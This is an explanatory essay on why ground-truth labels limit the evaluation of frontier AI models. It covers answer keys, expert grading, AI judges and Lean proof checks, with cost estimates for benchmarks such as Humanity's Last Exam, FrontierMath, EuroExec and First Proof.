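# Ground-truth labels as the limit on evaluating frontier and superhuman AI models

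## What counts as ground truth, and when does it run short?

AI developers, and the outside bodies that check their claims, measure what a model can do by giving it a test and counting its correct answers. That requires a reference, which machine learning researchers call *ground truth*, for deciding which answers are correct. For a long time, ground truth was easy to get. Early tests of image-recognition programs relied on large numbers of judgments that any adult could make, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. The models of 2026 write research-level mathematical proofs, and very few people can tell whether one of these proofs is correct, while for some proofs nobody can.

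### The basic terms

An *item* is one question or task in a test. Four items, from easy to hard, illustrate the other terms. The first is a sum, 17 + 25. The second is a medical question: which of four antibiotics should a doctor avoid for a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin? The third is a research proof of a statement that a mathematician has proved but not yet published. The fourth is an open conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved.

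A *gold label* is what an evaluation treats as the true verdict on an answer. If a model answers 42 to the sum, the gold label is "right". The sum and the medical question can both have an *answer key*, a stored set of correct answers that somebody writes once and evaluators reuse for every model. For the medical question, the key might list co-trimoxazole, which strengthens the effect of warfarin and can cause bleeding. A program compares the model's choice with the key, so nobody has to check it by hand.

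A research proof has no answer key that a program can match against, even when the mathematician already has a correct proof, because two correct proofs of the same statement may have hardly a line in common. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI systems on ten solved but unpublished problems. On one problem, about equations with random terms, a system found a correct proof by a different route from the human solution, and a program that matched texts would have marked it wrong. Proofs therefore need *expert grading*, in which a qualified person judges a particular model output. Graders of essays or treatment plans often work from a *rubric*, a list of criteria written in advance, but someone still has to read the answer and apply the criteria.

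A language model that does that reading in place of a person is called an *AI judge*. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) defines a score s(x, m(x)), which is 1 if model m's output m(x) on item x is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's true accuracy is the expected value of s over the whole range of items that the test samples from. An AI judge supplies a cheaper score, s̃, which agrees with s on some items but not others. The judge's verdict is therefore a proxy for a gold label, and when the judge is no better than the model under test, using it can reduce the number of gold labels needed only by a limited amount.

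An *oracle* is a source that answers every item correctly. Gold labels only approximate one. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) distinguish the probability that a model's answer matches the oracle's from the probability that it matches the answer human annotators settled on. Benchmarks often conflate the two. Accuracy measured against human labels is, strictly, a rate of agreement with people. This makes no difference for the sum, since a pocket calculator is as good as an oracle. For the medical question, a panel of pharmacists should come close. Proofs leave more room for doubt. Mathematicians accept a proof once other mathematicians have checked it and found it correct, as Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* explains, and Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal suspects that even some of the well-known and heavily scrutinised ones are flawed.

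### Where labels come from

Gold labels have four sources: a key written with the item, a grade given to each output, a later event, and a machine check.

When a test has an answer key, the expert work is done before any model takes the test, so grading the hundredth model takes no more expert time than grading the first. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models can learn with less human feedback, groups software tests with answer keys. Whoever sets a programming task also supplies a suite of tests, and a computer runs the model's program against them. Both methods require the person writing the item to know the answer, or at least what a correct answer must do.

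When experts grade outputs one by one, each new output needs its own judgement. First Proof, the project behind the ten unpublished problems, ran four AI systems in its second round and received 39 proofs. The organisers asked the people who wrote the problems to name mathematicians competent to judge the proofs, and after several rounds of invitations they had three referees for each problem, thirty in all. Two or three referees graded each proof without being told which system had written it. Their reports apply only to those 39 proofs. In October 2026, the project tested five systems on ten new problems and brought thirty reviewers together for two more days of grading (First Proof, 2026). The best system solved nine of the ten. Testing a new model on the old problems would also have required more grading, because the model would have produced new proofs.

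A claim about the future can be labelled by a later event, which forecasters call the question's *resolution*. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used the example of a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. No expert in 2023 could have known whether Argentina would win, but anyone could look up the result after the final. Some predictions can never be checked this way. If a court jails a suspect because a program predicts that he would offend again, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Similarly, a patient who recovers on the recommended drug might have recovered on another one.

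The fourth source is a machine check, which can grade answers even to open conjectures. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems from an online catalogue of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. All were open as of August 2026, so they have no answer key. A model passes an item by proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, tests the proof against basic logical axioms and rejects it if it finds a gap.

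Lean and an AI judge are both software, but they work very differently. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, AI models are statistical and fuzzy while Lean's kernel is hyper-literal, and programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

A proof released on 20 November 2026 showed how far such a check can reach. Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, had used its model Claude to help find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spaced. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checkers had passed it. The part that human experts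 had vetted was the statement of the hypothesis, a definition in Lean's shared library Mathlib. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matched that statement and was not an easier variant.

So a machine check still needs a small human label, because someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. That step is easy to skip. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean certificates for 42% of them. When the paper was written, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. Experts have to grade the results that lack a certificate.

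### Costly labels and unavailable labels

Xu and colleagues remark that asking an oracle may be "expensive or impossible". These are different shortages, though much writing on the subject conflates them. A label is *costly* if a competent person could supply it given enough money and time, and *unavailable* if no person could supply it at any price.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) groups costly labels with unavailable ones. It counts a task as superhuman if people can't reliably check the answer, or if checking it would cost far too much. These two problems need different remedies. A larger budget, cheaper graders, or a better choice of which answers to grade can help with costly labels, but not with unavailable ones, where an evaluator has to wait for an event, find a machine check, or settle for something weaker than a verdict on correctness. Fluri and colleagues make this distinction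 when they say their method differs from earlier work by focusing on cases where ground truth is "not merely expensive to obtain, but explicitly beyond human knowledge". Their method, the *consistency check*, tests whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together and needs no answer key.

I think whether labels are unavailable depends on the item and the kind of verdict one wants, rather than on whether the model is *superhuman*, meaning better than the best available human experts at the task in question.

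Chess programs are far stronger than any grandmaster, yet it is easy to tell who won a game. However, as Fluri and colleagues note, no human can judge whether a particular move was the best one. Ground truth can also be unavailable when a model is weaker than people. The language models of 2023 probably forecast worse than people did, but nobody could score their forecasts until the events had happened.

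Labels can also go from hard to obtain to unavailable as the pool of competent graders shrinks. Many thousands of doctors and pharmacists could mark the medical question, so an evaluator who distrusts one of them can ask another. For a research proof in a narrow field, the pool may be a few dozen people worldwide, all with other work to do. Second opinions become scarce, and the verdicts become less reliable. *First Proof* (2026), for example, set ten questions that their authors had already solved, and specified no formal grading scheme. In that first round, held in February 2026, the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, even though a correct proof was already known for each question.

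Part of the difficulty is that models write well enough that a referee can no longer reject a weak proof at a glance. Referees in the second round repeatedly saw proofs that explained the routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing "standard arguments". Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science that bad mathematics used to come with bad writing, and that AI has broken this signal.

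In the extreme case, no person is able to grade the answer. This happened in mathematics before it happened with AI. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that after years of review, the referees of a leading journal could not certify the proof as a whole, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. Alpöge's 17-million-line proof is a clearer case, since no human could read it. Both proofs also show that a machine can check an answer when people can't, provided that someone can state the problem in formal terms. This is possible far more often in mathematics than in medicine or law.

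Ground truth has run short once an expert's judgment is no more reliable than the answer being graded. An evaluator can still nearly always pay someone for a verdict, but no longer has a reason to treat that verdict as ground truth.

### What it means for labels to be the binding constraint

Dorner and colleagues write that high-quality annotations are "increasingly a bottleneck" in machine learning. Economists use a stricter term, *binding constraint*. A constraint is binding if relaxing it, with everything else held fixed, would improve the result, and slack if relaxing it would change nothing. A bakery with one oven and plenty of flour would bake more bread with a second oven, but not with more flour. The gain from one extra unit of an input is its shadow price, which is positive for the oven and zero for the flour.

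An evaluation requires test items, computing time to run the models, skilled work to get the best performance out of them, and labels. Labels are the binding constraint when more of them would improve the measurement but more of the other inputs would not. In practice, two inputs can both be short, and it is then useful to ask which would improve the measurement more for the same spending.

First Proof's October round looks like a case where ground-truth labels are the limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced its answers to the ten problems for $36, while grading all five systems took thirty mathematicians two days. Spending another $36 would only have produced more proofs to grade. Grading was not quite the only limit, though, because more referees would have made the verdicts on those ten problems more reliable but would not have added any problems.

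In the Erdős test, by contrast, Lean checks the proofs, so more referees would add almost nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models a budget of $300 per problem; GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others 0%. The test cannot rank the four models that scored zero, though larger budgets or easier problems might separate them.

Two tests in the same subject thus lead to opposite conclusions, which is reason enough to treat the scarcity of labels as a hypothesis rather than a premise. The hypothesis would be wrong if expert verdicts cost little compared with running the models, or if AI judges, later events and machine checks could replace most of those verdicts. It would also be wrong if scores stayed just as doubtful with ten times as many labels, for example because the models had seen the test items in training.

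## What does an expert-written question cost?

Organisers have advertised from $36 to $7,500 for a question and its answer key, depending mainly on whether current AI models can already answer the question. These prices leave out much of the work, because experts draft many questions that never reach the final test and often aren't paid for those.

### From draft to test item

Humanity's Last Exam shows the whole process, because its organisers published figures for most of the steps. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, assembled the test from outside contributions. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from quantum mechanics to classical ballet. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, most of them professors,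 researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers attracted them by offering a $500,000 prize pool and co-authorship to anyone whose question was included.

Each contributor had to supply a question, a short answer and a full written solution. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers rejected questions that a web search would answer and questions that asked for a proof or an explanation, which could not be graded automatically.

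The submission system then tested every draft question on several of the strongest models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. The system logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

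Human reviewers with graduate degrees read those 13,000 questions. Each question received one to three reviews, which included a score and suggestions for improvement. In a second round, the organisers and their most careful reviewers chose the final set. According to the instructions, a review should take three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five. The organisers later checked some questions more thoroughly by recruiting students from leading US universities to solve a sample in full. They also paid a bounty for reports of errors, and there turned out to be a fair number of errors.

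The last step is to keep some questions secret. Phan and colleagues released the 2,500 questions but held back a separate private set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones or tuned it to them. Some organisers keep nearly everything private, which affects how question writers work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, told people writing questions for one mathematics test not to put questions or answers on Slack, Discord, Google Drive or any other platform that might store them on someone else's servers.

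An organiser who also wants to know how people would score has to pay for that separately. Epoch AI offered each participant in its *FrontierMath competition* $150 for four and a half hours of solving problems, plus a share of $10,000 in prizes.

### What discarding easy questions does to the price

Suppose a draft costs w to write and r to review. A share p of drafts defeats the models, and a share q of those passes review. The organiser, or the authors between them, must then spend

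cost per kept question = w / (p × q) + r / q

For Humanity's Last Exam, p was about 13,000 / 70,000, or 19%, and q was about 2,500 / 13,000, also 19%. Each kept question therefore took about 28 attempts and five reviewed candidates. Some of those attempts were probably small changes to an earlier draft, because the organisers encouraged authors to adjust a question when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The same process also produced the private set, so the true yield is a little better than one question per 28 attempts.

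Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, offers $61 to $77 an hour in *Applied Mathematics Benchmark Specialist*, an advertisement for people to write and check test questions. At $70 an hour, the first round of reviewing costs between $18 and $91 per kept question. If an attempt took half an hour on average, which is a guess, the writing would cost $980 per kept question.

The prize money averaged $200 per kept question but was unevenly distributed. The organisers gave $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 questions earned no money. The experts who wrote those questions worked for co-authorship, which became more valuable in January 2026, when *Nature* published the work as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A less prominent project could not count on recruiting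 a thousand experts this way.

Better models raise the price by lowering p. If the models learned to answer half of the drafts that used to defeat them, p would fall by half and the writing cost per kept question would double, while the reviewing cost would stay the same. Better models also raise w, because authors must draw on knowledge that fewer people have. The price can rise steeply. *A New Frontier-Level Math Benchmark*, published in 2025 by the Korean government-backed project Nova-Math, offered $36 for an easy question at the level of a school contest, $72 for a medium one, and $326 for a hard one comparable to the most difficult problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For a question that current AI could not solve, and that typically only a few specialists could, it offered $3,623, which is eleven times the price of an Olympiad-level problem and a hundred times the price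 of an easy one.

Some of the apparent difficulty that organisers pay for in this way comes from chance. The organisers considered an exact-answer question for Humanity's Last Exam only if o1 got it wrong, yet o1 scored 8.0% on the finished test. Models answer inconsistently, so a model can get a question wrong once by chance. Phan and colleagues deliberately left such questions in, and they warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

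### FrontierMath and its hardest tier

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The original set had 300 problems in three tiers, from undergraduate to research level.

Epoch AI's account of who funded the work gives no total cost, but its job advertisement *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)* gives some idea of the rates. It offered full-time authors with PhD-level training $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 per question, depending on difficulty, and the institute expected them to earn about $10,000 a month. That leaves $8,000 from questions, or eight questions a month at the top rate and about 27 at the bottom one. Including the monthly payment, each question would cost between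 $375 and $1,250, and 300 would cost between $112,500 and $375,000. This range is only a rough guide, because the advertisement does not name FrontierMath and the institute was preparing more than one mathematics test, as Epoch AI's *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking* shows. The range also leaves out the salaries of the staff who ran the project.

The best models solved less than 2% of these problems when Epoch AI first tested them. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that by April 2025 o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, solved around 20%. Epoch AI then moved on to a fourth tier, with problems that would challenge even an academic mathematician, and offered the author $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. At Mercor's hourly rates, $7,500 would pay for more than two and a half weeks of full-time work.

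To finish the tier, Epoch AI brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend in May 2025. Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, posed what he considered a good PhD-level problem, but o4-mini solved it in about ten minutes, which made it useless for the test. The group eventually found ten problems that o4-mini could not solve. Thirty people working for two days comes to six expert-days per problem, not counting preparation, since Epoch AI expected everyone to arrive with a problem based on their own research.

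The finished tier had 50 problems. If each earned its author the full reward, the rewards totaled $375,000, the same as the top estimate for the 300 problems in the first three tiers.

### Who pays, and who owns the questions

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, apart from a pilot that the investor Nat Friedman funded. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and answers to anyone else.

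OpenAI could also see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3. Epoch AI has since said it should have told contributors more, and that it will tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part.

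A developer that holds the answers to a test can gain from them without training on them directly, for example by comparing several versions of a model on the test and releasing the one that scores best. The holdout gives some protection, because an outsider can compare a model's results on the held-out problems with its results on the rest. For the fourth tier, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, five of them from the holdout. The model therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of those OpenAI could see, the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped. With only eight solved problems, however, this result can rule out only a large advantage.

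Epoch AI owns outright a later project, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of unsolved problems, each with a program that can check any proposed solution. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the project. Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs to anyone, and the proceeds help pay for more problems, where the main cost is paying mathematicians. OpenAI is the only buyer so far, so a developer still contributes part of the money, but it can no longer decide who else may see the questions.

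### Five ways to find authors

Ways of sourcing questions differ mainly in who bears the loss when a question fails, and with prizes it is the question's writer. This makes prizes cheap for the organiser and attracts people from fields that recruiters would not have considered. It also brings in many poor submissions, which someone has to sort. Since writers only need questions that the models get wrong, a trick question or a very obscure fact works as well as a deep problem. Phan and colleagues added their two rounds of human review partly for this reason.

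Under hourly contracts, the buyer rather than the author bears the cost of discarded drafts. Authors paid by the hour have less reason to pass off a weak question as a good one. The buyer can also pay for careful checking, as Mercor does by hiring some mathematicians to write questions and others to verify them. But the bill grows as the models improve, even if the number of finished questions doesn't.

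Data vendors such as Mercor pay both by the hour and by the item. Mercor advertised $85 an hour to gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad and $50 to people who had only taken part, while in *IMO Experts* it pays for each problem or review it accepts. Vendors can find qualified people quickly, but their customers include the leading AI developers. A developer that orders test questions from a vendor is therefore buying the test for its own models. The same specialists may also write training material for that developer, and writers tend to reuse their ideas.

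Invited workshops probably produce the best questions at the hardest level. At the Berkeley workshop, participants could improve each other's problems and test them on the model immediately, and a panel of judges assessed the problems in each field. But the price per question is very high, and organisers can only invite people they have heard of. In a small field, the same few people may both write and judge the problems.

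In-house staff are the easiest to supervise and the most likely to still be around when a question needs correcting. But they can't cover every subject, because no institute employs a specialist in every branch of mathematics, let alone every science. When Epoch AI advertised for someone to lead a mathematics test of about 1,000 questions, the main duty was to find and manage outside contractors.

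Some organisers avoid the cost of writing questions altogether. Adamczewski and Bloom took their test problems from the catalogue of Erdős's questions. This works only where a list of good problems already exists and a machine can check the answers. The checking program can itself cost a lot. According to the call for contributions to Epoch AI's Open Problems on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel, pay varies with the work involved, which usually depends on how complex that program is.

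None of these methods guarantees independence, which depends more on the contract than on how the question writers were found. Prize competitions and commissioned tests can each be open or secretive. To judge independence, an outsider needs to know who owns the questions, who has seen the answers, and whether anyone can stop the tester from publishing a bad result.

### How long a question stays useful

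A test eventually reaches *saturation*, when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. FrontierMath's fourth tier reached saturation in fourteen months.

The questions date from July 2025. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives o4-mini the best score that month, 6.3%, which is three of the 48 private problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, puts the best score at launch at about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was scoring 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

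Spread over fourteen months, $375,000 in rewards comes to about $27,000 a month, or $536 a month for each problem. The real figure is probably higher, because the rewards do not cover travel, judges or staff, and the set needed repairs. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults affecting two problems, re-graded old answers to one and reran the stronger models on the other, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June it corrected twelve problems and removed seven, which left 43. The corrected version was in use for about three months before it saturated.

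Counting all fourteen months as useful is also generous. In July 2025 most leading models scored zero on the tier, so it could not rank them any better than a saturated test. If the tier separated the leading models for only half that time, each useful month cost twice as much. However, the cost is spread over every model tested, and a saturated test can still show whether a small or cheap model has caught up with last year's leaders.

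Continually replacing a test's questions can keep it useful for longer. Phan and colleagues planned a version of Humanity's Last Exam, called HLE-Rolling, that would be regularly updated with corrections and new questions. But the new questions have to be ones that the newest models get wrong, so each will tend to cost more than the question it replaces.

An organiser also can't buy answer keys for questions that no author can solve. At Berkeley, the mathematicians were already discussing a fifth tier of questions that even the best of them couldn't solve.

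## What does it cost to grade answers that have no key?

Proofs, treatment plans and business proposals need expert grading, and evaluators have to pay for that grading again with every new model because each model writes new answers.

### The bill for each new model

Five numbers determine the bill:

grading cost = models × items × graders per answer × hours per answer × hourly pay

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, published four of the five. They tested six models on 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, for instance a personnel decision in Germany that has to go through a works council. The 47 experts who wrote the questions, from finance, marketing, business and product management, also graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Two experts graded each answer. An expert needed about five hours for the six answers to one question, or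 50 minutes per answer, so the work came to

6 × 413 × 2 × 5/6 hours = 4,130 hours

which fits the total of more than 4,000 hours that they report. At $70 an hour, the rate used above for question writers, that is $289,100, or about $48,000 per model. The real bill was probably lower, because the experts received a monthly stipend based on early-career salaries in their own countries. Even so, $289,100 is over three quarters of the estimated rewards for FrontierMath's fourth tier, and it buys verdicts on only six models.

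An evaluator can reduce any of the factors. Arnal and colleagues calculate that 150 questions would have been enough to rank their six models, which would have cut the grading to 1,500 hours. Using one grader per answer instead of two would have halved the grading time but made the grades somewhat less reliable.

A seventh model would add 688 hours if the same experts graded it. But they worked part-time and could leave whenever they liked, and Arnal and colleagues expect to lose access to their time, which would make it infeasible to test newer models without repeating the whole study. New experts could grade the seventh model, but they might be stricter or more lenient than the old ones, so a higher score wouldn't show that the model was better. Even within the original group, two experts' scores for the general quality of the same answer had a correlation of only 0.29, where 1 would mean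 that their scores rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. The safest remedy is for the new team to regrade the old answers too, which brings the total for adding one model to 4,818 hours. Regrading only a sample of them would take much less time and would probably reveal any large difference in strictness.

Blind comparisons avoid part of this problem, because the grader only has to decide which of two pieces of work is better. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) used them to grade realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals from the same occupation saw a model's work next to a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and chose between them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. At $70 an hour, having one grader per comparison would therefore cost more than $15,400 per model for the 220 public tasks. The human work stays the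 same from year to year, so later graders can compare new models against it. However, the better of two legal briefs can still cite the wrong statute, and a comparison alone would not reveal that.

### What a rubric saves

A rubric lets experts do part of the work before the test, but it saves them little time if they still have to apply it. Every EuroExec question came with its author's checklist of five to ten requirements, and grading still took over 4,000 hours. Rubrics save experts much more time when the criteria are specific enough for an AI judge to apply.

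For OpenAI's *HealthBench*, Arora and colleagues (2025) had 262 physicians write 48,562 different criteria for grading answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance, or deduct them for recommending a dangerous dose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then checked each answer against the criteria for that conversation. The physicians' work is a fixed cost, so testing another model adds only the cost of computing time.

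The saving is larger when answers take longer to read. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace and colleagues at OpenAI asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, including writing code and running experiments. Together with the papers' original authors, they split the task into 8,316 requirements that a grader can check one at a time. An expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt at one paper, while their AI judge cost about $66. At $70 an hour, 20 hours of an expert's time would cost $1,400.

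Whether a rubric is worth writing depends on how many models it will grade. Suppose an expert needs r hours to write the rubric for one item, and that without it g experts would each spend h hours on every answer. Leaving aside the fee for the AI judge, the rubric pays for itself after

r / (g × h) models

If a PaperBench rubric took 40 hours to write and one expert would have needed 20 hours to grade each attempt without it, the rubric starts to save time after two models. If one expert can grade an answer in five minutes, a rubric that takes an hour to write saves time only after twelve models, and the test may be saturated by then.

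*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the fixed cost as well. It measures how much relevant knowledge AI research agents include in long reports. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 followed links between Wikipedia articles to build a tree of related topics. It then wrote 144 research requests and 44,102 criteria, each of which a report meets by covering one particular link. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 2,304 reports from 16 agents on about 306 criteria each, for a total of some 706,000 verdicts. At 30 seconds per verdict, a person would have needed about 5,880 hours, more than all the EuroExec experts together worked. The agents included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, successors to two of the models in EuroExec, and testing another agent would require no new experts.

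People still have to check the judge. Huang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones and found a macro-F1 of 0.893. This measure counts both false alarms and misses, and would be 1 if the judge and the people always agreed. The result is good evidence that the judge grades reports much as people do, though it can't show that the criteria are the right ones. The check also has to be repeated to some extent, because a judge that was reliable on last year's answers may be less reliable on those of a stronger model.

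AI judges can also rank models correctly but give them the wrong scores. When Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro grade the EuroExec answers, its scores for general quality put the six models in the same order as the experts' scores did. But it gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst 2.72 where they gave 3.04, which widened the gap from 1.10 points to 1.82. This would matter little to a developer choosing between models, but anyone checking whether the best model was good enough for the job would overestimate it. Evaluators can correct some of this error statistically with a sample of expert grades.

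### What a rubric misses

A rubric can list only the merits its writers thought of, so an answer that is good in some other way may score badly. A problem from First Proof's second round shows how this could happen. It asked for which probabilities a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses holds. The two mathematicians who set it thought the most important step in their solution was connecting the problem to a conjecture from another part of combinatorics. The system built at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University didn't make that connection, but it proved the inequality for a different family of values. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, all three referees judged the mathematics correct and new and asked only for minor revisions. A rubric based on the human solution would probably have given most of its points to the step the system left out.

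*QEDBENCH* (2026) reports a test of university-level proofs in which 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading. Each problem had its own rubric, but graders had to give full marks to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference solution. Graders therefore needed to recognise when an unfamiliar proof was complete, which is the expertise a rubric was meant to make unnecessary.

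The problem is worse when the criteria are hidden and narrow. Each tree in DRBench Pro starts with 50 branches, and a single research request uses ten of them. The agent sees only the request. An excellent passage on a subject from one of the other 40 branches, or on something that Wikipedia does not link to, earns nothing. This makes the best agent's score of 57% hard to interpret. The missing 43% may include both serious gaps and links that a sensible researcher would have left out.

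A rubric can also favor the people who wrote it. For 33 of the EuroExec questions, the person who wrote the question and its checklist also wrote an ideal answer. These answers passed 92% of the time, while the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, passed 57% of the time on the full set. To pass, an answer had to satisfy at least 60% of its checklist, and the human writers knew what was on it. They had also revised their questions and checklists, about 30 times on average, until a smaller AI model could satisfy no more than 60% of the checklist. Some of the gap therefore comes from how the test was made. Expert preferences are better evidence that the human answers were stronger. Experts who graded the answers blind also ranked them by preference, and put the human answer ahead of every model's in 74% of cases.

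Those rankings give a rough idea of how much a checklist leaves out. An expert's ranking of the six models' answers agreed with that expert's checklist marks on about five-sixths of answer pairs. In the rest, the expert preferred the answer that met fewer requirements. Some of these disagreements come from taste or inattention, but some likely reflect merit that the checklist did not mention.

### When only a few people can grade

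Rubrics and inexpensive graders are rarely adequate for research mathematics. First Proof's organisers had no funding for their first round in February 2026 and left discussion of the answers to a public message board. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that experts would need days to vet the submissions and were questioning some credible-looking proofs almost as soon as the official solutions came out.

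Meanwhile, the developers assessed their own results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on the day of the release that six of the company's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gave the number as at least five, with several others still under review. The company had changed its mind about Problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

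Google DeepMind had more trouble grading the proof that its research agent, Aletheia, wrote for Problem 8, a question about smoothing surfaces made of flat pieces. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that three outside specialists judged the proof correct. A mathematician inside the company then expressed doubts, so the team asked more people and ended up with seven opinions, four from specialists and three from mathematicians in neighbouring fields. Five reviewers called the proof correct, while one specialist and one mathematician from a neighbouring field called it incomplete.

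None of the seven experts claimed to have found an error. Most thought parts of the argument were sketchy, and they disagreed about whether a proof that sketchy met Feng and colleagues' standard of "publishable after minor revisions". Consulting more experts did not settle the matter, because the experts already agreed about the mathematics.

Aletheia's total depends on how one counts such a split. Feng and colleagues went by the majority and counted six problems solved. *RMA* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for the same ten problems. At least three newly recruited experts judged each problem independently, without knowing which system had written a proof. A proof counted as correct only if every expert accepted it, and as inconclusive if they disagreed. Under that rule, the split among the seven opinions on Problem 8 would make it inconclusive, and Aletheia's total would fall to five.

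For the second round, in June, the organisers raised money and defined the grading standard more closely. Referees rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection, and the top two grades counted as a pass. A gap needed only minor revisions if the referee judged that a competent mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. A correct proof could not fail for bad writing or missing citations alone. This standard would have helped with Problem 8, where the seven experts had no such test.

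The thirty referees met at Harvard for two days and graded the 39 proofs under random animal names. They could ask each other mathematical questions, but each had to reach their own verdict. The editors then combined the verdicts into one decision per proof.

The referees still disagreed about three proofs, though none of these disagreements affected whether a proof passed. One referee found a proof about the symmetries of infinite structures essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions. Three referees recommended major revisions to a proof about von Neumann algebras, a kind of infinite-dimensional algebra, though one placed it between major revisions and rejection. The hardest case was a proof about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, because it relied on a claim that the system had wrongly presented as known. The referees spent a long time trying to prove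 the claim and came to think it was probably true, but debated whether the gap called for major revisions or rejection. The editors rejected the proof.

Moskowitz writes in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct proofs were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Other proofs contained errors that only a specialist was likely to catch. In one, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro derived the required result in a few steps from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the geometer who had set the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. On another problem, a referee complained that a proof borrowed heavily from the referee's own paper without citing it. That paper was by the mathematician who had set the problem, so the organisers had evidently used the problem's author as a grader in that field.

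Thirty people working for two eight-hour days comes to 480 hours, or about 12 hours per proof, shared between two or three referees. At $70 an hour, that time would cost $33,600, compared with $9,116 for running all four AI systems. For ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the cheapest system, a proof cost about $12 to produce and would have cost about $860 to grade. The organisers actually gave the referees what they call modest research funding. These figures leave out the time spent recruiting referees and editing their reports.

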